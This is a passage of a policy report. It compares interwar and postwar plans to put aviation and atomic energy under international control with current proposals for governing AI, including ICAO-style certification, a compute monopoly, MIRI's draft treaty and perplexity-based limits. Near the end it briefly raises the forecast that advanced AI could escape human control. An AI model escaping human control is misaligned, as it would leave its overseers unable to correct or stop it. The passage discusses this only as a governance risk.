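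The fifth freedom caused the most trouble. The Australian diplomat Hodgson, in *Hodgson to Evatt* (1944), gave the example of an American airline flying five aircraft a day to London. The United States wanted the right to send all five on to Australia, picking up passengers anywhere on the way. American airlines could then compete on the route between Australia and New Zealand, while Australia would gain nothing comparable. The British looked for a formula to limit this traffic, but a formula that suited the long routes of South America would have overwhelmed the local airlines of Europe.

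Both sides had commercial reasons for their principles. Adolf Berle, the chief American delegate, had claimed before the conference that American airlines carried 80 percent of the world's prewar external air commerce. The Australian official McVey reported in *McVey to Bruce* that Berle warned Congress would resist any arrangement that reduced what it saw as America's rightful share. The United States also had most of the transport aircraft, because Britain had concentrated on fighters and bombers. But the British Empire had many of the places where long-distance aircraft needed to land. A British official quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *Air Transport* (1944) said that without an agreement, a country with landing fields could bargain just as well as one with planes.

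Swinton thought the Americans were inconsistent, because their own Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each domestic route. His point was a good answer to the claim that regulation would keep aircraft on the ground, but it did not address the American objection to an international board, which Congress could not control.

The two sides agreed about sovereignty. According to *The Air Conference*, a newspaper report of the opening days, Berle ruled out "alienating or qualifying" a country's sovereignty over its air. The British White Paper, quoted in Hansard for 20 October 1944, also proposed to reaffirm that sovereignty. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention accordingly repeats the principle from the 1919 Paris Convention. Lykotrafiti's *Liberalisation of International Civil Aviation* explains that Article 6 applies the principle to airlines, which need a country's permission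 to run a scheduled international service into or over it.

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began permanent work after the convention took effect on 4 April 1947. The delegates had drafted twelve technical annexes on subjects such as radio, maps, air traffic control and accident investigation. ICAO sets standards in these fields, but a government that cannot follow one may notify the organization that its practice differs. ICAO does not own airliners or decide how many flights a country may run.

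By January 1945 about 28 countries had signed a separate agreement on the first two freedoms. The United States had found fewer than twenty partners, mostly in Latin America, for an agreement on all five. Otherwise countries had to exchange commercial rights in bilateral deals. Several more attempts at a general agreement failed over the next few years.

### The United Nations, 1944–48

In the last years of the Second World War, the Allies' strength in the air revived interest in an international air force. Zaidi (2021) finds in *Air Power for a United Nations* that its American supporters included both advocates of international law and a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the aircraft industry. In Britain, some supporters hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans, and others to gain influence over an integrated Europe. Holman notes that even Spaight, who had insisted that a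 superstate must come first, now called the bomber the "ideal weapon for smothering aggression".

When American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in August 1944, the Soviet Union proposed an international air force. The Americans and British preferred contingents that remained part of national forces, and the Soviet delegation gave way. The UN Charter provides for national squadrons that can operate together, which is closer to what Cecil suggested in 1922 than to anything Davies or Noel Baker wanted in the 1930s. Zaidi describes the Dumbarton Oaks blueprint as including an international air force that remains in the Charter, which is true only in a loose sense.

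Under Article 43, members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, available to the Security Council when it calls for them. They do so only under special agreements that set the number and type of forces, their readiness and their general location. Each state must ratify its agreement under its own constitution. Until a state has signed an agreement, the article does not oblige it to provide any particular soldiers or aircraft.

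Article 45 says members must hold national air contingents "immediately available" for joint enforcement, so that urgent action is possible. The Security Council decides the contingents' strength and readiness with the help of the Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The Council can do this only within the limits set by the Article 43 agreements, so Article 45 cannot work without those agreements.

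The permanent members could also veto any use of force. Davies had wanted an international force stronger than any possible enemy, but the Security Council could never order its force against the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China.

The Military Staff Committee reported in April 1947 on the principles that should govern the forces. Its members agreed on 25 of 41 articles. The Soviet Union disagreed with the United States and Britain on the most important of the other 16, and usually with France and China too.

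| Question | Soviet Union | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What should each permanent member contribute? | Forces equal in size and composition | Forces of comparable value, but of different kinds |
| Where should the forces wait? | On their own country's territory | Also at bases their country lawfully held abroad |
| Must members provide bases? | No, because Article 43 mentions only rights of passage | Yes, as part of the "facilities" in Article 43 |
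| When should the forces go home? | Within 30 to 90 days of the end of the operation | As soon as possible, at a time set by the Security Council |

The dispute over contributions affected aircraft most directly. If all five permanent members had to supply the same forces, none could contribute more bombers than the weakest air force among them could. The Americans thought this would waste their strength. The Soviet Union feared that unequal contributions would give the United States control of the air and sea forces, and that a right to bases would let Western troops settle near its borders under the UN flag.

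They also disagreed widely on the total size of the force. In provisional estimates that summer, the United States suggested 3,800 aircraft, while Britain and the Soviet Union each suggested 1,200, so not every disagreement followed Cold War lines. The Security Council could not resolve the disputes over principle, and in 1948 the committee reported that it could go no further. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

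### Explanations of the failures

Sovereignty mattered in all three negotiations and is the most obvious explanation for their outcome, but it comes close to restating that governments would not give up control. Britain would not let others decide when it had to fight in Europe, the Chicago delegates reaffirmed each country's control of its airspace, and the Americans and British insisted on national contingents at Dumbarton Oaks. Yet governments accepted some limits on their freedom when they saw a clear benefit. Under the Chicago transit agreement, for example, many let foreign airliners cross their territory because their own airlines gained the same right elsewhere. Sovereignty alone does not explain why they saw too little benefit in international ownership or command.

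Governments failed to agree partly because the strongest states in each negotiation did not trust one another with the proposed institution. France wanted a League strong enough to restrain Germany, while Germany wanted to escape the restrictions it already had. The Soviet Union expected the United States to dominate a UN force. The main rivals at Chicago, Britain and the United States, were allies in the war but still disagreed about who would profit from the regulations.

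Commercial advantage was central at Chicago. It mattered less at Geneva, though it figured in British worries about the Empire's airlines and in the French offer to share out aircraft orders. It does not explain the deadlock in the Military Staff Committee.

Imperial interests did not always work against international control. At Geneva, they led Britain to defend colonial bombing. At Chicago, the empire gave Britain landing fields to bargain with, but Britain still argued for a strong international regulator because unrestricted competition would have favored the Americans. In the Military Staff Committee, overseas bases were a problem mainly because the Soviets were suspicious of the West.

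Holman argues that support for an international air force rose and fell with faith in internationalism and fear of the knock-out blow. This fits the British campaign, which grew in the early 1930s, when both were strong, and faded as the League failed in one crisis after another. But Holman is mainly explaining why people wanted an international air force. Governments failed to agree on one at Geneva even though the fear of bombing was near its height, so fear and idealism could lead governments to discuss the idea but were not enough to produce an agreement.

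The war then weakened the theory behind the fear of bombing, because bombing killed enormous numbers of people but aircraft alone did not bring victory. Even Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who had commanded the RAF's elite pathfinder bombers, gave aircraft no special place in the plan for an international force that he published in 1945.

The atomic bomb, which could destroy a city in one attack, revived the theory later that year. Internationalism was also strong, and the UN Charter had just committed its members to provide air contingents. If these conditions had been enough, the Military Staff Committee should have had a better chance than the Geneva conference. Holman himself blames the Cold War for the failure that followed.

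Of these causes, then, only sovereignty and distrust among the leading states clearly recur in all three cases. Three failures cannot show that either one makes agreement impossible, because there is no successful case to compare them with. The cases are not independent either, since Britain and the United States played leading parts in each, and the delegates of 1944 knew what had happened at Geneva. The failures also do not show how an international air force or airline would have performed. France proposed at Chicago to try international ownership on one route, which might have provided some evidence about airlines, but the proposal never came to a vote.

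## How the history has been applied to atomic energy and AI

### From aircraft to atomic energy

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, internationalists who had wanted to take aircraft away from governments began to argue for the same with atomic energy. Zaidi's book follows them through both campaigns and finds the same technological internationalism in each.

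In 1944 Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, argued that an international air force could be "an effective spearpoint for police action", as quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025), a review essay that covers Zaidi's book. Wright then turned to atomic energy and in April 1946 published a draft convention on it, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) lists among its sources.

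The continuity between the proposals for aviation and those for atomic energy is clearer among the campaigners than in the official American plan for atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of that plan and drew on the ideas of his fellow atomic scientists. His arguments resemble those of the aviation campaigners, but the resemblance does not prove that he borrowed from them.

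The plan appeared in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. It judged inspection alone too weak and proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. States could have power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for weapons. This was meant to solve the atomic version of convertibility, but denaturing does not work.

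The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that, if the system broke down, no state would gain too much by seizing the plants on its soil. Noel Baker had tried to solve the same problem by basing the air police in small countries, though Zaidi and Dafoe do not draw the parallel.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN in June. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, added swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Baruch Plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

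The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In *Change, Hope, and the Bomb* (1963), Lilienthal concluded that the search for a single solution had been a mistake. His verdict carries weight because his plan was the most detailed attempt at such a solution. Governments later agreed on partial measures, such as limits on nuclear tests and on the spread of nuclear weapons. But a more modest plan might not have succeeded in 1946 either. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure, including Stalin's determination to have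 a bomb, and that better policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

### From atomic energy to AI

Chesterman reports that Zaidi's book uses the term AI only once, on the last page, where Zaidi describes AI, like aviation and atomic energy, as bringing economic growth, arms races and possibly human extinction.

Zaidi went much further in the 2021 report he wrote with Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. But they took their lessons from the Baruch Plan rather than from aviation, partly because the bomb appeared suddenly, many influential people thought it threatened human survival, and the country with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They wrote in a footnote that aviation may be the "next best analogy", and in the conclusion they suggested studying the Geneva talks of 1932.

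Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons. The most hopeful is that governments may adopt proposals that would normally seem naive if a technology is spectacular enough and international politics is already in crisis. Another is that supporters have different motives and often change their minds. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, once wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize in return for atomic information. By September 1945, shortly before he retired, he had dropped that condition and was urging international control. Officials who care mainly about national power can turn a proposal into policy, as Baruch did, but they may also abandon it quickly.

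The aviation negotiations support this lesson about half-hearted supporters, because French and British officials at Geneva privately doubted their own governments' plans. Zaidi and Dafoe do not examine these negotiations.

Secrecy did a great deal of damage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen his information. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Secrecy also misled military planners, who asked for 196 atomic bombs in January 1946. The United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

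Public opinion influenced policy but was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. Technical experts also had influence, since nobody else on the committee could have drafted Oppenheimer's plan, but politicians dismissed the scientists as naive and kept them away from the final decisions.

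The other lessons are that governments mostly get by without a clear plan, that a workable agreement is hard to reach even when negotiators are willing to compromise, and that cooperation can be risky. For example, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States might also have shown it which Soviet plants to bomb. The fear was realistic because several American generals favored a preventive attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between the Baruch Plan and atomic strikes on its nuclear plants.

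Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from it in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, and AI already has uses throughout the economy. Its dangers are harder to see, its accidents may be harder to prevent, and it would be harder to inspect. A country that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from more of them, but a country might keep gaining from better AI. By 1946 the world had also seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. AI research was more open than atomic research, although Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that fear of misuse has since made researchers less willing to share their work.

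In a footnote to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) calls the aviation plans one of the few broad campaigns to limit the spread of a technology because people considered it dangerous in itself. That is only half right, since the campaigners wanted fewer national bombers but also hoped for a flourishing world airline. Trager's own proposal for autonomous weapons is quite different, in that a few powerful states would keep the weapons and stop others from getting them, as under the nuclear non-proliferation system.

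### Borrowing from ICAO

The most developed use of aviation as a model for AI governance draws on ICAO, the standards body created by the Chicago Convention. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries in much the same way as ICAO.

ICAO audits how well each country oversees its aviation and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration, however, can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. A government whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

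The AI organization would work in four steps.

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and write them into their own laws.
2. National regulators license AI development. In one version they would license large training runs, the companies behind them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organization checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, then certifies the country as a whole. It could also monitor companies directly for governments that lack the staff.
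4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The organization could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishment for breaking the agreement, which usually depends on states' willingness to impose it, would then be automatic unless states acted together to prevent it.

Trager and colleagues do not mention that this model relies on the national sovereignty that the interwar campaigners opposed. The United States can shut out a foreign airline because the Chicago Convention left every state in control of its airspace. World Airways would have removed airlines from national control, whereas ICAO's standards have force because governments can still refuse entry to foreign airlines.

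The model has some weaknesses when applied to AI. Customs officers cannot tell which AI systems went into a product as easily as airport officials can tell which country an airliner comes from. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also think that the great powers have similar interests in aviation but not in AI, where a government might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. Even in aviation, the common interest was limited. The United States and Britain agreed on technical standards at Chicago while fighting over routes and fares.

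### Monopoly and the nuclear analogy

The ICAO model covers only civilian AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect its standards to reduce some civilian risks but not to stop a military race, so they also consider stronger measures, including an international monopoly. Under a monopoly, a single body would control the most advanced AI, probably by controlling the supply of the chips needed to build it. Inspectors would not have to examine how every country used its large computing centers, because countries would not have their own. But a state or group of states might take control of the body and use it against everyone else.

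World Airways and the League air force look like precedents for the monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, but their discussion cites only the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The aviation plans would have offered a useful contrast. Noel Baker wanted bombproof hangars to protect the League's aircraft from hostile governments, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting a monopoly's computers in a vulnerable place, so that any major power could destroy them if necessary.

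Chesterman sees proposals to put AI under global experts as a sign that technological internationalism has survived. He is skeptical about comparing AI with nuclear energy, which uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials found in only some places. AI is a vague term for something with a very wide range of uses. Atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither.

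Chesterman also has doubts about politics and institutions. In 2024 the UN's members adopted a Global Digital Compact that did not mention an AI agency, although the secretary-general had favored one. UN bodies are badly suited to dealing directly with private companies, and often oppose doing so. Chesterman himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, so he is not hostile to the general idea.

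None of these objections is about aviation, though the point about materials would partly apply to it, because aircraft, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. The problem with private companies seems less serious for aviation, since ICAO deals with governments and leaves them to regulate the airlines.

### Comparing aviation with AI

None of these writers compares the aviation plans with AI feature by feature, so the comparisons below are this report's own unless attributed to one of them.

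Civil and military uses overlap more in AI than they did in aviation. An airline had to fit its aircraft with bombs to use them in an attack, and Noel Baker thought they would make poor bombers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect any sufficiently capable AI system to have both civil and military uses. They describe how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had a list of 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Many were only predictions, and somebody would still have had to make the chemicals. But monitoring factories for conversion work, as a government could do with airliners, would not have prevented the search.

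Inspectors can see only part of the equipment used for AI. They can count advanced chips and find large data centers, much as they could have counted airliners and aerodromes. But Trager and colleagues point out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that a determined state could steal a trained model. The air police could have stopped a raid by destroying the aerodrome it came from, but destroying a data center would not remove copies of a model elsewhere. An international body would therefore need to act earlier, while companies were buying chips or training models.

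Private ownership makes aviation a better comparison for AI than atomic energy. In 1946 the American government controlled its whole atomic program, while many airlines were private companies. Chesterman cites figures showing that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models tracked in 2022. But governments in the 1930s already owned the best bombers and could have handed them to the League, while a government today would first have to take the most advanced AI from the companies that built it.

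The Chicago conference of 1944 is a better guide than Geneva to how the leading power might behave. The United States dominated air transport by then and refused to give an international authority any real commercial power. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a country with a large lead in AI to be just as reluctant, and think that limits would be easiest to agree on before anyone gets far ahead. As Trager puts it, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The Baruch Plan is a partial exception, but it let the United States keep its bombs until the plan's final stage.

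Like the aviation plans, proposals to control AI also rely on forecasts of decisive power. The knock-out blow was a prediction, as is the claim that advanced AI could give one country control over the others or escape human control altogether. The atomic bomb, by contrast, had already destroyed two cities when Baruch spoke. To support his view that defenses against autonomous weapons will be weak, Trager quotes Baldwin's line about the bomber, which he says was true in 1932. But the Second World War disproved the knock-out blow theory's prediction that bombing would bring a quick surrender.

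That error does not show that forecasts about AI are exaggerated. Groves made the opposite mistake when he underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that AI has advanced faster than informed observers expected.

### Two current proposals

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict some kinds of research, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using many existing AI systems.

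This proposal is closest to international policing, though it would use inspectors and have no equivalent of Noel Baker's fighter planes. The coalition would not take over the AI companies, so this is not international ownership. The nearest aviation precedent is the attempt at Geneva to limit military aircraft and supervise civil ones.

MIRI's draft faces a problem that Emery-Xu and colleagues identified a year earlier. They found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. Countries gave up biological weapons, for example, when the strongest of them already had nuclear ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues could also have cited Geneva, where plans to internationalize aviation failed. To agree to MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to believe that superintelligence is a greater threat to both of them than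 they are to each other.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports a different proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to the article, they suggest using perplexity as the measure, which describes how well a model predicts text.

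This is a proposal for common standards, like ICAO's. But an agreement among companies alone would lack the government audits and threats of exclusion that make airlines' home countries take ICAO seriously. A company that broke the agreement might lose only its reputation, unless governments turned the limits into law.

Limiting AI models by perplexity alone, a measure of how well they predict text, also resembles the French plan of 1932, which sorted aircraft by weight. Baldwin objected that scientists would get around limits on aircraft size with better bombs, and a similar objection could apply to perplexity limits. Companies might look for ways to make models more capable without making them better at predicting text.
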